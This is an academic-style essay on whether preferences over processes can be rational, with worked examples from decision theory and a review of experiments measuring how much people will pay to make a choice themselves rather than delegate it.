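Maurice can object that staying at home is really two outcomes. Call it *Hᵣ* when the alternative was Rome and *Hₘ* when the alternative was mountaineering. Then his preferences form a straight line:

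*Hᵣ > R > M > Hₘ*

Under Broome's rule, the objection succeeds only if looking cowardly gives Maurice a good reason to prefer *Hᵣ* to *Hₘ*. If it doesn't, *Hᵣ* and *Hₘ* are the same outcome and his preferences are circular again.

Broome also offered an alternative that lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires a rational person to be indifferent between two outcomes if the difference between them gives no good reason to prefer either. Maurice may then treat *Hᵣ* and *Hₘ* as different outcomes. But if cowardice is not a good reason to prefer one to the other, he must be indifferent between them. His ranking puts one above the other, so he is irrational on this version too.

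### The kidney, the treat and the mango

Peter Diamond raised the best-known test case in 1967, in reply to Harsanyi. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, put it in terms of a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to treatment. Many people would rather the hospital held a fair lottery than simply gave the kidney to either patient. If the only outcomes are ANN (Ann gets the kidney) and BOB (Bob gets it), expected utility theory would have to satisfy both of these:

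*u(ANN) < 0.5 × u(ANN) + 0.5 × u(BOB)*

*u(BOB) < 0.5 × u(ANN) + 0.5 × u(BOB)*

That is impossible, because the average of two numbers can't be higher than both of them.

The preference also violates separability, a condition on which expected utility theory depends. Under separability, we compare two options only by the circumstances in which their results differ. Suppose Ann wins the kidney on heads and Bob on tails. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney whether the hospital tosses the coin or chooses her outright, so only tails matters, when Bob gets the kidney under the coin toss and Ann gets it otherwise. Preferring the coin toss to giving Ann the kidney therefore amounts to preferring Bob as the recipient. By the same reasoning, preferring the coin toss to giving Bob the kidney amounts to preferring Ann, and nobody can hold both preferences at once.

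Changing how the theory treats risk doesn't help. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to risk, can't represent this preference either, because there too a lottery is never worth more than its best prize.

Bob's claim to the kidney is as good as Ann's, but he gets a chance at it only if the hospital holds a lottery. It is rational to care about that, so under Broome's rule "Ann gets it by lottery" and "Ann gets it outright" are different outcomes. If saving either patient is worth 10 and treating the loser fairly is worth another 2, then giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 10, and the lottery is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. Preferring the lottery is therefore consistent with expected utility theory.

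In 1989, the economist Mark Machina extended the story. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then argues that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. His mother answers that he has had his chance. If Abigail getting the treat is the same outcome after the toss as before it, Benjamin has a point, and whichever child loses can keep demanding another toss.

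With the numbers from the kidney case, giving Abigail the treat was worth 10 before the toss and is worth 12 after it. Another toss can't raise that value and would probably lower it, since Abigail would have to risk something she had fairly won. Machina used the story to defend people whose preferences violate expected utility theory. He argued that they needn't be inconsistent over time, because a risk that has passed can still matter. Under Broome's rule, the mother's preferences don't violate the theory.

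The mango example is less clear-cut. Not wanting to be greedy is a legitimate reason for a guest to distinguish taking the last mango from being given it by an insistent host, and so is disliking disapproving looks. An unthinking habit of politeness is a more doubtful reason, since someone who follows a rule without any view of its purpose may have no reason to prefer one mango to the other.

If the basket is full of mangoes, nobody goes short. Under Broome's rule, "a mango I picked" and "a mango my host picked" are still different outcomes if it is rational to value picking for its own sake. But people disagree about whether it is. Someone who thinks choosing can't have intrinsic value will count only one outcome, and will call anyone who counts two irrational. We can't use the rule to settle this disagreement, because we have to settle it before we can apply the rule.

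So the rule settles some cases. Under it, someone can't defend inconsistent choices by calling a mango on a blue plate a new outcome, but the mother's defence succeeds. Where people disagree about what is worth caring about, the rule turns a disagreement about preferences into one about outcomes, and for the intrinsic value of choosing, this does little more than relabel the disagreement.

### Asking the person instead

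Broome's rule also implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which many economists would not want to accept. He aimed his argument at moderate Humeanism, named after David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans hold that no single preference is irrational unless it rests on a false belief, but that preferences can be irrational if they don't fit together. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If people may split outcomes as they please, their preferences over the choices they actually face can never fail to fit together. But any limit on splitting makes some preferences irrational in themselves, which a Humean can't accept.

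James Dreier tried to save the Humean by judging Maurice's preferences by what Maurice himself cares about, rather than by a philosopher's list of good reasons. If Maurice prefers mountaineering to home because of how it looks to turn the mountains down, he should prefer "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. If he does, his preferences are consistent. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational.

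Mamou's counterexample is a woman called Mauricette. She has Maurice's three preferences, but she prefers mountaineering to staying at home simply because she loves skiing. She minds going to Rome when she could have stayed at home, because it makes her homesick. Her preferences make sense, yet she needn't prefer "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering, so she fails Dreier's test for Maurice. The obvious fix is to split Rome instead of home in her case. Mamou replies that we would then have to examine every comparison of this kind before we could call anyone rational, which is a lot to require of people.

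He is right that the test for Maurice doesn't carry over unchanged, but the checking may take less work than he fears. We don't need to examine every comparison if the person can tell us which feature matters to her, because that feature should affect her other choices too. If the fruit lover left the mango because it was the last one, he should also leave the last biscuit. If he mentions a feature only once, to get out of one contradiction, it doesn't explain his choice.

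Philip Pettit's view partly supports this. He holds that people care about a prospect's properties, not the prospect as such, so decision theory needs an account of which properties make two outcomes the same. Pettit would take that account from our everyday understanding of why people act. Mamou finds this step unsupported and wants a separate theory of how people represent their choices. Until someone supplies one, the best check is probably to look for the same feature in other choices. This check also works for procedural utility. An office worker who says she values picking her own week of leave should also value picking her own desk, or be able to say what makes the desk different.

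### Outcomes that no act can secure

Splitting outcomes causes a more technical difficulty for expected utility theory, called the domain problem, even when everyone agrees on where to split. In Leonard Savage's version of the theory, an act is a list that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The theory requires a person to have preferences over all such lists, including lists that no real act could match.

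Suppose a guest doesn't know whether her host would pick a mango or an apple for her if she left the choice to him. Those two possibilities are then the states of the world.

| Act | If the host would pick a mango | If the host would pick an apple | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a mango | Mango I took | Mango I took | Yes |
| Leave it to the host | Mango he chose for me | Apple he chose for me | Yes |
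| Make sure of a mango he chose for me | Mango he chose for me | Mango he chose for me | No |

The bottom row is impossible because it gives her a mango of the host's own choosing in a situation where he would choose an apple. She could order him to pick the mango, but then it wouldn't be his own decision. She may well end up with "the mango another chose for me by their own decision", but no act of hers can guarantee it. Likewise, no hospital can guarantee that Ann wins the kidney in a fair lottery.

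The theory needs these odd acts to measure utility. Savage's method assumes that each outcome is available for certain, so that one can compare it with gambles over other outcomes. If "the mango he chose for me" is never available for certain, an observer can't infer from any real choice exactly how much better it is than "the mango I took".

One response is to let the guest compare impossible acts in her imagination. She can surely say that she would be more pleased if her host gave her the mango unprompted. Dreier's test also relies on imagined comparisons, because nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "home, when the alternative was Rome". This seems acceptable to me as philosophy, but it means economists can't infer such preferences directly from choices, which WARP was meant to let them do.

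### Sandbu on valuing processes

Perhaps we can include processes in preferences and still test choices for consistency. Sandbu (2007), in *Valuing Processes*, builds on Sen's work to extend the formal theory of preference so that people can rank processes together with their results. He shows that choices still satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) if preferences meet certain separability conditions.

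Separability means that a person's ranking of one part of a package doesn't depend on the rest of it. An office worker who prefers a week in July to one in September, whether she or her manager picks, ranks weeks separately from choosers. Even if she puts a high value on picking, we can predict which week she hopes her manager will assign from the one she would choose herself. The fruit lover fails this condition because his ranking of fruit depends on who chooses. A theory that assumes this kind of separability has real content, because a person's preferences can violate it, but it excludes the cases that led Sen to take the chooser into account.

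Sandbu also argues that people often value a process non-instrumentally, but in a way that depends on what the process achieves. He calls this dependent non-instrumental value. Suppose the office worker fills in a form to choose her week, and her manager throws the forms away unread but happens to give everyone the week they asked for. She would probably feel cheated if she found out. She valued filling in the form only because she thought it determined her week, so its value depended on its function. Yet that value was separate from getting a better week, since she got the same week anyway.

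Sandbu explains the intrinsic value of a process by what it symbolises and what it is evidence of. Being allowed to choose might symbolise an employer's respect for a worker, and choosing well might be evidence of her competence. On this account, the intrinsic value of choosing can vary with what is at stake. A choice between two identical biscuits determines almost nothing, so it would be a poor symbol of respect and poor evidence of competence, and we shouldn't expect people to pay much for it. We can test this prediction, so this part of Sandbu's paper does more than give that value a new name.

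### Including what could have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson take another route and change the theory of choice itself. In their view, what the kidney lottery adds is a fact about what could have been: Ann got the kidney, but Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way. They build such counterfactuals into a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people have preferences over propositions. The desirability of a proposition *A* is

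*Des(A) = Σ Des(w) × Prob(w given A)*

where *w* runs over the possible worlds in which *A* is true. In words, it is the average desirability of the ways in which *A* could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if *A* is true.

Suppose July leave is worth 320 francs to the office worker if she picks it and 300 francs if her manager assigns it. Suppose also that, if she gets July, there is a 75% chance she picked it. The proposition "I get July" is then worth 0.75 × 320 + 0.25 × 300 = 315 francs. Splitting it further by the colour of the ink on the leave roster would still give 315, as long as she doesn't care about ink. In Jeffrey's theory, as Bradley and Stefánsson stress, the recommended act doesn't depend on how finely one describes the problem, whereas in expected utility theory it may.

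This removes much of the need to decide how many outcomes there are. It also removes the domain problem in its original form, because "my manager picks July of his own accord" can have a desirability even though the worker cannot make it true. But Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle whether it is rational to care about the ink, which is the question Broome's requirement of indifference was meant to answer.

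For Bradley and Stefánsson, a world includes both who gets the kidney and who would have got it if the coin had landed differently. "Ann gets it, and Bob would have" can be worth 12 while "Ann gets it, and would have anyway" is worth 10. Broome's rule gave the same numbers, but the explanation differs. Broome once asked, rhetorically, how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. He can say that the unfairness to Bob actually happens, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson let the unrealised possibility matter directly.

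They call the opposing assumption, that only what actually happens matters, ethical actualism. It is easy to confuse with separability, but they show that neither implies the other. Given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, a person maximises expected utility exactly when her attitudes satisfy both. They think both demands are unreasonable, and conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility.

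The same treatment covers a famous puzzle due to Maurice Allais. A person can take £2,400 for certain or draw one of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay £2,500, 66 pay £2,400 and one pays nothing. Most people take the certain sum. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34 in 100 chance of £2,400 and a 33 in 100 chance of £2,500, and most people choose the £2,500. In each case the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so under separability people should ignore them and make the same choice both times.

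A common explanation is regret. Getting nothing is worse for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain. Regret in this sense requires that the person could have acted differently, so it matters who made the choice. If her bank had picked the risky ticket without asking her, she might be furious with the bank, but she would have no decision of her own to regret.

A sceptic could still say that this is just a more elaborate way of writing the process into the outcome, with "Bob would have got it" in place of "the hospital tossed a coin". Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, argues that the desirability of a counterfactual doesn't reduce to that of factual propositions. If he is right, counterfactuals add something that a longer description of the actual outcome would leave out. But they don't restore a test of consistency, because the theory doesn't limit which counterfactuals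 a person may care about.

Comparing different ways of reaching the same outcome helps to identify what a person values about choosing. When an office worker picks July for her leave, she would have got September if she had preferred it. A coin toss by her manager removes this link between her tastes and her leave, so if she minds getting July that way, she may value the link. A manager who knows her tastes and always follows them keeps it. If she still minds, she must care about something else, perhaps that he could have decided otherwise, or that he was the one who picked.

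## How experiments measure the value of choosing for oneself

If the office worker would pay to pick her own week even when her manager always picks the one she wants, she must value choosing for herself. But few real delegates are that reliable, and people have little reason to trust one who is. Experimenters therefore have to separate the value of choosing from several other reasons for keeping a choice.

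### Why keeping a choice proves little

Suppose the worker wants a dry week, and a colleague who follows the forecasts offers to choose one for her. If she declines, the obvious explanation is that she expects to choose better herself.

She may overestimate how well she chooses. If the colleague finds a dry week 60% of the time and she believes she manages 70%, keeping the choice looks sensible to her. If her true rate is 50%, keeping it lowers her chance of a dry week by ten percentage points. An observer who knew only the true rates might conclude that she likes choosing, when she is actually overconfident.

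Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, could lead to the same refusal. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour they bet on. If the worker knows how often she gets the weather right but not how often her colleague does, she may avoid him for the same reason.

Fear of regret may lead the worker to keep the choice, because she would hate to have let someone else pick a wet week, or to hand it over, because she would hate to have picked one herself. Unlike the other two explanations, regret depends on who chose, so it is arguably part of procedural utility. But someone who keeps a choice only to avoid regret may neither enjoy choosing nor value her independence.

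### Asking people what they expect

The most direct way to deal with overconfidence is to ask people how well they expect to do. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants bet on either themselves or a matched partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately asked participants how likely they thought each was to answer correctly.

Given their beliefs about who was likely to be right, participants who wanted only to maximize their expected earnings would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. Participants did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings as a result. This is the control premium, the expected payoff a person gives up to choose rather than have a delegate choose. For example, if a woman thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and her partner has a 70% chance, and a winning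 bet pays 10 francs, betting on herself lowers her expected payoff from 7 francs to 6.

Mistaken beliefs don't distort this comparison, as long as people report them accurately. Ambiguity aversion still could, because most people know more about their own general knowledge than about a stranger's. Pride could also affect quiz bets, because someone who bets on her partner is admitting that he probably knows more. She may give up money to avoid that even if she doesn't care who makes decisions.

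Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used a task that gave participants no knowledge to be proud of. The 50 participants saw two coloured shapes at a time and tried to pick the better one. The researchers told them to look for the rules, "if any", that made some shapes better, but there were no such rules, and everyone was right half the time.

In half of the trials, a correct choice won £10 and a wrong one won nothing. In the other half, a correct choice lost nothing and a wrong one lost £10. After 120 practice trials, participants could let an advisor choose for them. They knew that the advisors were computer algorithms, and each trial had a new one. The screen showed the advisor's success rate and its fee, which participants paid only if it chose correctly.

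When the prize is £10, an advisor who is right 80% of the time and charges £2 only on a win earns the participant an average of 0.8 × (£10 − £2) = £6.40. Delegating is therefore better than guessing, which earns an average of 0.5 × £10 = £5. The researchers chose the advisors so that delegating was the better option on half of the trials.

Participants delegated on only 29% of trials. When delegating was the better option financially, they still kept the choice almost half the time (47% for gains and 48% for losses). When keeping the choice was better, they delegated only about 5% of the time. If they had merely been careless, the two kinds of mistake should have been about equally common. On average, they were about £0.70 per trial worse off than if they had always taken the better option.

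Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also asked participants how often they thought they picked the right shape, and used a separate set of gambles to estimate each person's attitudes to risk and losses. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, can't explain the result very well. The screen showed the advisor's success rate but not the participant's own, so ambiguity aversion should have made people delegate more.

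The evidence on regret is less direct. If people delegated unpleasant choices to avoid blaming themselves, they should have delegated more when they stood to lose money, but they delegated equally often for gains and losses. They also never learned how individual choices in this part had turned out, so they had little to regret.

One possible objection is that participants estimated their accuracy only once, at the end. Someone who expects to be right half the time overall may still have a strong hunch about a particular pair of shapes, and keep the choice for that pair. But in one experiment from an earlier draft, *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016), 26 participants had to decide whether to delegate before they saw the shapes, so they could have no hunch about them. They still delegated on only about 30% of trials.

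The draft also reports a control premium for that experiment. Participants became indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the advisor was worth £7.53 on a winning trial, £2.53 more than their own guess. The premium for losses was £2.85. Participants put their own accuracy at 49.9% on average, so overconfidence can't explain the premium. In the draft, the researchers presented the advisors as earlier participants, so these figures may not apply to advisors that people knew to be algorithms.

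### Finding the point of indifference

Bartling and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't require people to state their beliefs. In the first part of their experiment, a "principal" starts with the right to make a decision, which she can keep or hand over to a delegate. In the second part, she puts a price on the gambles that her own decisions led to, with no mention of delegation.

In the first part, whoever holds the decision right picks one of two versions of a joint project and an effort level of up to 100, which is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The holder pays for the effort. In the first of the ten games, effort costs 0.01 × effort² points, so an effort of 60 costs 36. A failed project pays the principal and the delegate 100 points each. A successful one pays 220 points to the player whose preferred version was chosen and 190 to the other.

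Consider a principal who cares only about her own average payoff. If she keeps the right, her best plan is her own version with an effort of 60, which gives her

*100 + 0.6 × 120 − 36 = 136 points.*

(Efforts of 50 and 70 both give 135.) If she hands over the right, the delegate will presumably pick his own version. Success then adds only 90 points to her payoff, but he bears the cost of the effort. With an effort of 40 from him, she gets

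*100 + 0.4 × 90 = 136 points.*

She should therefore hand over the right if he puts in more than 40 and keep it if he puts in less.

The experimenters ask the participant who holds the right to decide for the lowest effort by the delegate at which she would hand it over. The delegate chooses his effort without knowing her minimum. If his effort reaches it, he gets the right to decide, and otherwise she keeps it. They ask for a minimum because, if they asked only whether she wanted to delegate, her answer would depend on how hard she expected him to work.

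She does best to state her true point of indifference. Suppose that point is 40 but she asks for 30. If the delegate has chosen 35, the right goes to him and she gets 131.5 points on average when she could have had 136. If she asks for 50 and he has chosen 45, she keeps the right and gets 136 when she could have had 140.5. She can only lose by misstating it, so her best answer does not depend on how hard she thinks he will work.

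### Pricing the two lotteries

Now suppose the principal asks for a minimum of 60. Her choices define two lotteries:

| | Chance of success | Her payoff if it succeeds | Her payoff if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the right | 60% | 220 − 36 = 184 | 100 − 36 = 64 | 136 |
| She hands it over, and the delegate just meets her minimum | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

Delegating pays her more whether the project succeeds or fails, yet her minimum implies that she is indifferent between delegating and keeping the decision right. She may place an intrinsic value on the right, or she may want to spare the delegate the cost of the effort. He gets 190 or 100 points if she keeps the right, but is left with 184 or 64 if she delegates.

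In the second part, each principal therefore faces her own lotteries again, with the same payments to another participant but no decision to hand over. For each lottery, she states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure sum she would accept in its place. A computer then draws a random number. If the number is at least as high as her stated sum, she gets that many points. Otherwise, she plays the lottery.

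This again makes it best to answer honestly. Suppose the lottery is worth 126 points to her but she says 140. If the computer draws 130, she has to play a lottery worth 126 when she could have had 130.

At the minimum she sets, the principal is indifferent between keeping the decision right and handing it over. The right's intrinsic value is therefore the certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery minus that of the control lottery, which she faces if she keeps the right. Suppose she values the control lottery at 126 points and the delegation lottery at 147. The intrinsic value of the right is then 147 − 126 = 21 points, or 21 ÷ 126 = 16.7% of the value of the control lottery. Using average payoffs instead would give only 154 − 136 = 18 points, because it would ignore her dislike of risk, which lowers the value of the riskier control lottery more.

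Bartling and colleagues found an average intrinsic value of 16.7% in the experiment, the same as in the example. The minimum and the certainty equivalents come from the same person, so her attitudes to risk and to the other participant's pay affect both and largely cancel out. Bartling and colleagues also tested participants for loss aversion and for the illusion of control, the feeling that one can influence chance events. Neither was correlated with the intrinsic value.

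The intrinsic value combines what a principal likes about keeping the right to decide with what she dislikes about handing it over. A principal who enjoys being in charge and one who hates being subject to someone else's decisions could both have an intrinsic value of 21 points.

A bigger worry is that the intrinsic value is measured as a remainder, so it includes any other reason for setting a high minimum. For example, some principals might set a high minimum as an opening bid, hoping to make the delegate work harder. This can't work because the delegate chooses his effort without seeing the minimum, but people used to bargaining could easily make the mistake. The experimenters tried to prevent such mistakes by showing principals both lotteries before they confirmed their choices, though this can't have caught all of them.

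### Stakes and conflicts of interest

The ten games in the first part differ in two ways. First, games 6 to 10 repeat the first five with all payoffs and costs doubled. The researchers expected the intrinsic value to grow with the stakes rather than stay fixed, much as a person might pay more to choose her own house than her own lunch. Second, the principal and the delegate disagree about the project more in some games than in others. In the first game, the principal gets 30 points less from the delegate's preferred version than from her own. In the fourth she gets 60 less, and in the fifth both versions give each of them 260 points, so they have nothing to disagree about. Some political scientists hold that a person has power only if her decisions affect someone with opposing interests. If people value decision rights as a form of power in that sense, the intrinsic value should disappear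 in the fifth game.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) provide some evidence on both points. They replicated the experiment at the University of Cologne with almost the same instructions and software, and 60 people in the role of principal. Their 2020 discussion paper reports an average intrinsic value of 17.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the original 16.7%. It was significantly above zero in all ten games, including the two without any conflict over the project. So people can value a decision right without a conflict of interest, though a conflict could still affect how much they value it. The main results also held at both levels of stakes. Since intrinsic value is measured as a percentage, this fits the expectation that its value in money grows with the stakes.

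A replication this close makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke. But it can't show whether the remainder is the value of deciding, because a flaw in the method would affect both experiments equally. If some principals in Zurich treated the minimum as an opening bid, some in Cologne presumably did too.

### Two people with one decision right

Buffat and colleagues also put pairs in the role of principal. The two members could chat for as long as they liked but had to agree on every answer. Earlier research had found that teams tend to behave more like the textbook decision maker, who cares about payoffs and not about procedures, so the researchers expected teams to place less intrinsic value on the decision right than individuals would.

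The 30 teams had an average intrinsic value of 17.6%, about the same as individuals. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked members whether they had felt excluded and whether they had given up at some point. The average intrinsic value was 8.6% in the 21 teams where both members answered no to both questions, and 38.7% in the other nine.

They conclude that teams which work well together care mostly about the instrumental value of a decision right. This is possible, but nine teams are very few, and the published abstract calls this part of the analysis exploratory. Members of the unhappy teams were also more likely to confirm a proposal before discussing it (33% against 10%). Teams that talk less may simply make more mistakes, and since the intrinsic value is a remainder, it would include those mistakes. However, individuals have no teammates to come into conflict with, and their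 average was still about twice that of the harmonious teams. If having a teammate check one's reasoning prevents mistakes, some of the 17% found for individuals may also be due to mistakes.

### Making the options equally good

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, give each participant two options that she considers equally good and ask what she would pay to pick one herself. Her payoff doesn't depend on which option she gets, so she has no instrumental reason to pay, and no instrumental value has to be subtracted from the amount she states.

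The options are lotteries again, because their value is easy to adjust in small steps. Lottery A pays 600 points with a probability of 25% and 1,600 points with a probability of 75%, an average of 1,350 points. Lottery B pays 600 points or a higher prize, each with a probability of 50%. Participants choose between A and B ten times, and only the higher prize in B changes each time.

Someone who considers only average payoffs is indifferent when the prize in B is 2,100 points, since 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 2,100 = 1,350. Someone who dislikes risk needs more, say 2,300. An algorithm picks each new prize to narrow down her switching point as much as possible. It also checks her consistency, for example by offering a version of B so good that her earlier answers imply she should take it. Ten choices are enough to locate a perfectly consistent person's switching point to within 10 points, which are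 worth less than a penny.

In the second step, the participant sees lottery A next to the version of B that she considers equally good. She can pick one herself at a stated price, or let another participant pick for free. The other participant gets the same fixed payment either way. She makes this decision ten times at different prices, some of them negative, so that she gets a bonus if she chooses for herself. The highest price at which she still wants to choose is the intrinsic value of choosing.

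Using two lotteries that the participant values equally deals with most of the rival explanations. An overconfident participant may think she picks lotteries better than a stranger, but that shouldn't matter when she has just shown that she has no favourite. Ambiguity aversion shouldn't matter either, because she is equally happy with whichever lottery the stranger chooses. Regret is harder to exclude, because two lotteries that look equally good beforehand can still turn out differently. She might pay to choose for herself if she would blame herself more for a bad result after letting a stranger choose.

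### What the simpler method found

The researchers ran the experiment online in 2021 and 2022. Of the 1,792 people in their data, they dropped 370 whose choices between A and B gave no usable point of indifference, such as people who always picked the same lottery. That left 1,422 participants.

On average, they were willing to pay 67 points to choose for themselves, or 5.0% of what lottery A pays on average. But the median was only 12 points, less than 1%, so a minority with strong feelings accounts for much of the average. The participants differed in direction too:

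| Value placed on choosing | Share of participants | Average amount |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 53.8% | 184 points to choose (14% of the lottery's value) |
| Zero | 19.1% | 0 |
| Negative | 27.1% | 119 points to have someone else choose (9%) |

More than a quarter of participants were therefore willing to give up money to avoid choosing, even though they had nothing to gain from the stranger's judgement.

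The results depend on whether participants were indifferent between the two lotteries. If the first step had misjudged someone's switching point, she would prefer one lottery and have a good reason to pay to choose. Freundt and colleagues checked this in several ways. Among the most consistent 49% of the sample, whose switching points they knew most precisely, the average value of choosing was 5.6%. Of these people, 54.7% placed a positive value on choosing and 21.8% a negative one. The researchers also estimated that a consistent chooser could still gain less than 1% of the lottery's value by picking the better lottery.

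Among the 743 people who chose for themselves, 49.3% took lottery A and 50.7% took lottery B. This even split doesn't show that each person was indifferent, since half the group might strongly prefer A and the other half B. The better evidence is that people whose version of B had a higher prize were no more likely to take it. If the higher prize had more than made up for their dislike of risk, they should have taken B more often.

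A smaller laboratory experiment with students at the University of Fribourg gave similar results at higher stakes. The students were willing to pay an average of 43 points to choose, or about 3% of the lottery's value. The median was zero, and 45.5% of the students were willing to pay something. The difference from the online sample was not statistically significant.

The 5.0% average also depends on the delegate. It fell by half in a further experiment that replaced the other participant with a coin toss.

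### Why questionnaires don't predict it

Psychologists usually study autonomy with questionnaires. Freundt and colleagues gave participants in the 2021 survey five standard measures of how much they think they control their own lives, how autonomously they feel they act, how capable they believe they are, how much they want to be in control, and how much freedom they think they have. None of these was clearly related to how much people would pay to choose. The strongest correlation was about 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

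Most of these scales measure how much control people think they have, which may differ from how much they want. This explanation works less well for the scale that measures desire for control, where we would expect a link. Perhaps people who want to run their own lives don't care about choosing between two lotteries. Or perhaps questionnaire answers don't match decisions about money very well, since other researchers have found only weak links between the preferences people report and the choices they make when money is at stake.

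Trust in other people didn't predict how much people paid either, as we would expect if they weren't paying to avoid a bad decision by the stranger. Men paid more than women on average, and people who described themselves as willing to take risks paid more than cautious people. The difference in risk attitudes also suggests that people weren't paying out of fear of the stranger's choice, because that fear should have made cautious people pay more.

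### Why the estimates differ so much

The averages range from 5% to about half of what people could expect to earn:

| Study | What people could keep | Average value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | A bet on their own quiz answer | 8–15% of expected earnings |
| Bartling and colleagues | Control of a joint project | 16.7% of the control lottery's certainty equivalent |
| Buffat and colleagues, individuals | Control of a joint project | 17.0%, measured in the same way |
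| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, 2016 draft | A guess between two shapes | £2.53 for gains, when a guess was worth £5 |
| Freundt and colleagues | A pick between two equally good lotteries | 5.0% of the lottery's average payoff |

Some of the variation comes from how the researchers calculated the percentages. Lottery A pays at least 600 points and averages 750 points above that minimum. As a share of those 750 points, 67 points is about 9% rather than 5%. The control lottery in the worked example pays at least 64 points, and the same adjustment raises 16.7% to 34%. A wrong guess between two winning shapes pays nothing, so that figure of about half doesn't change. The adjusted results are no closer together, but the adjustment shows that the original percentages aren't on a common scale.

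The real stakes were also small. In the shapes experiment, the researchers paid each participant the average result of ten trials drawn from 120, so giving up £2.53 on one trial reduced a participant's expected pay by about 2 pence. People who willingly give up pennies might be more careful with a month's wages, though the students in Fribourg didn't behave very differently when the stakes went up.

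Freundt and colleagues think their estimate is lower than earlier ones mainly because their method better isolates the value of choosing. Ambiguity, imprecise measurement and leftover instrumental benefits could all have inflated the earlier figures, which seems likely to explain at least part of the gap. When researchers calculate an intrinsic value by subtraction, they also count any overlooked reason for keeping a choice as part of that value.

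The experiments also gave people control over different things. A principal who keeps her decision right sets the terms of a project and determines part of another person's pay. A participant in the quiz experiment relies on her own knowledge. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, a person controls only which of two equally attractive lotteries they get. People could value these kinds of control differently even if every measurement were perfect.

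The 5% figure may also be too low as a general estimate. On Sandbu's account, a choice that settles almost nothing has little intrinsic value. Making the two lotteries equally good removed the instrumental value of choosing, but it may also have removed some of the intrinsic value. A manager who always picks the week the worker wants would avoid this problem, because the choice still matters to the worker but she loses nothing by leaving it to the manager. No experiment here reproduces that situation, which would require participants to be certain that a delegate would pick the option they liked best.

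All of these experiments also ask people whether they want to delegate, and being asked may affect their answer. Freundt and colleagues point out that someone who pays to choose when asked might have been happier if another person had picked a lottery for her without asking. The office worker's manager assigned the week without asking whether she wanted to pick it herself. How much she minds that may differ from what she would have paid to prevent it.

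## Why people keep a choice, and why some pay to give it up

The office worker could have several reasons to insist on picking her own week of leave, even though her manager would pick the same one. She may dislike having her summer depend on someone else's decision (independence). If her pick also determines which weeks are left for her colleagues, she may enjoy that influence (power). Or she may want to carry out plans she has already made for July (self-reliance). These terms come from Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

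How much a person would pay to keep a choice doesn't show why she wants it. Researchers can separate the possible reasons by changing who gets the choice if she gives it up.

### Replacing the other person with a program

Ferreira and colleagues ran Bartling and colleagues' delegation game with students in France and Japan. Their results cover 274 students who played the principal, the player who starts with the right to decide. For some principals, the delegate was another student, as in the original game.

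For other principals, the agent was a computer program. They knew that it always picked the version of the project that paid its own side more, and that it drew its effort at random between 0 and 100. With no other person in the game, they had nobody to be independent of or have power over, so only self-reliance could apply.

In the remaining sessions, the program decided on behalf of a student who took no part in the decisions but received the delegate's payoffs. Principals in these sessions could want power, because their decisions affected that student's pay. But independence couldn't be a motive, because handing over the right to decide didn't expose them to another person's decision.

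| The delegate | Motives that could apply | Value of the right, France | Value of the right, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 points | 19.3 points |
| A program acting for a passive student | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A program alone | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Subtracting one row from another gives the value of each motive. In France, independence is worth 41.3 − 42.4 = −1.1 points and power 42.4 − 36.5 = 5.9, neither significantly different from zero. In Japan, both are negative (−12.1 and −9.5), but significant only at the lenient 10% level. Self-reliance, the bottom row, is worth 36.5 points (about 90 euro cents) in France and 40.9 in Japan, and is highly significant in both countries.

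Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter and called the result surprising. Japanese principals valued the right twice as much when the delegate was a program as when it was a person. The difference of about 22 points is statistically clear, although its two components are not.

The published p-values imply that the French estimates have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so independence could still account for up to 12 points and power for up to 18. The data rule out either motive accounting for most of the 41 points, but not a smaller contribution from either.

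Self-reliance is measured as whatever value remains when no other person is in the game, so it could include mistakes. One suspected mistake, that principals treat the minimum effort as an opening bid, now looks less likely. Some principals faced a program that draws its effort at random, which nobody can bargain with. In France they valued the right to decide about as much as principals facing a person did, and in Japan they valued it more.

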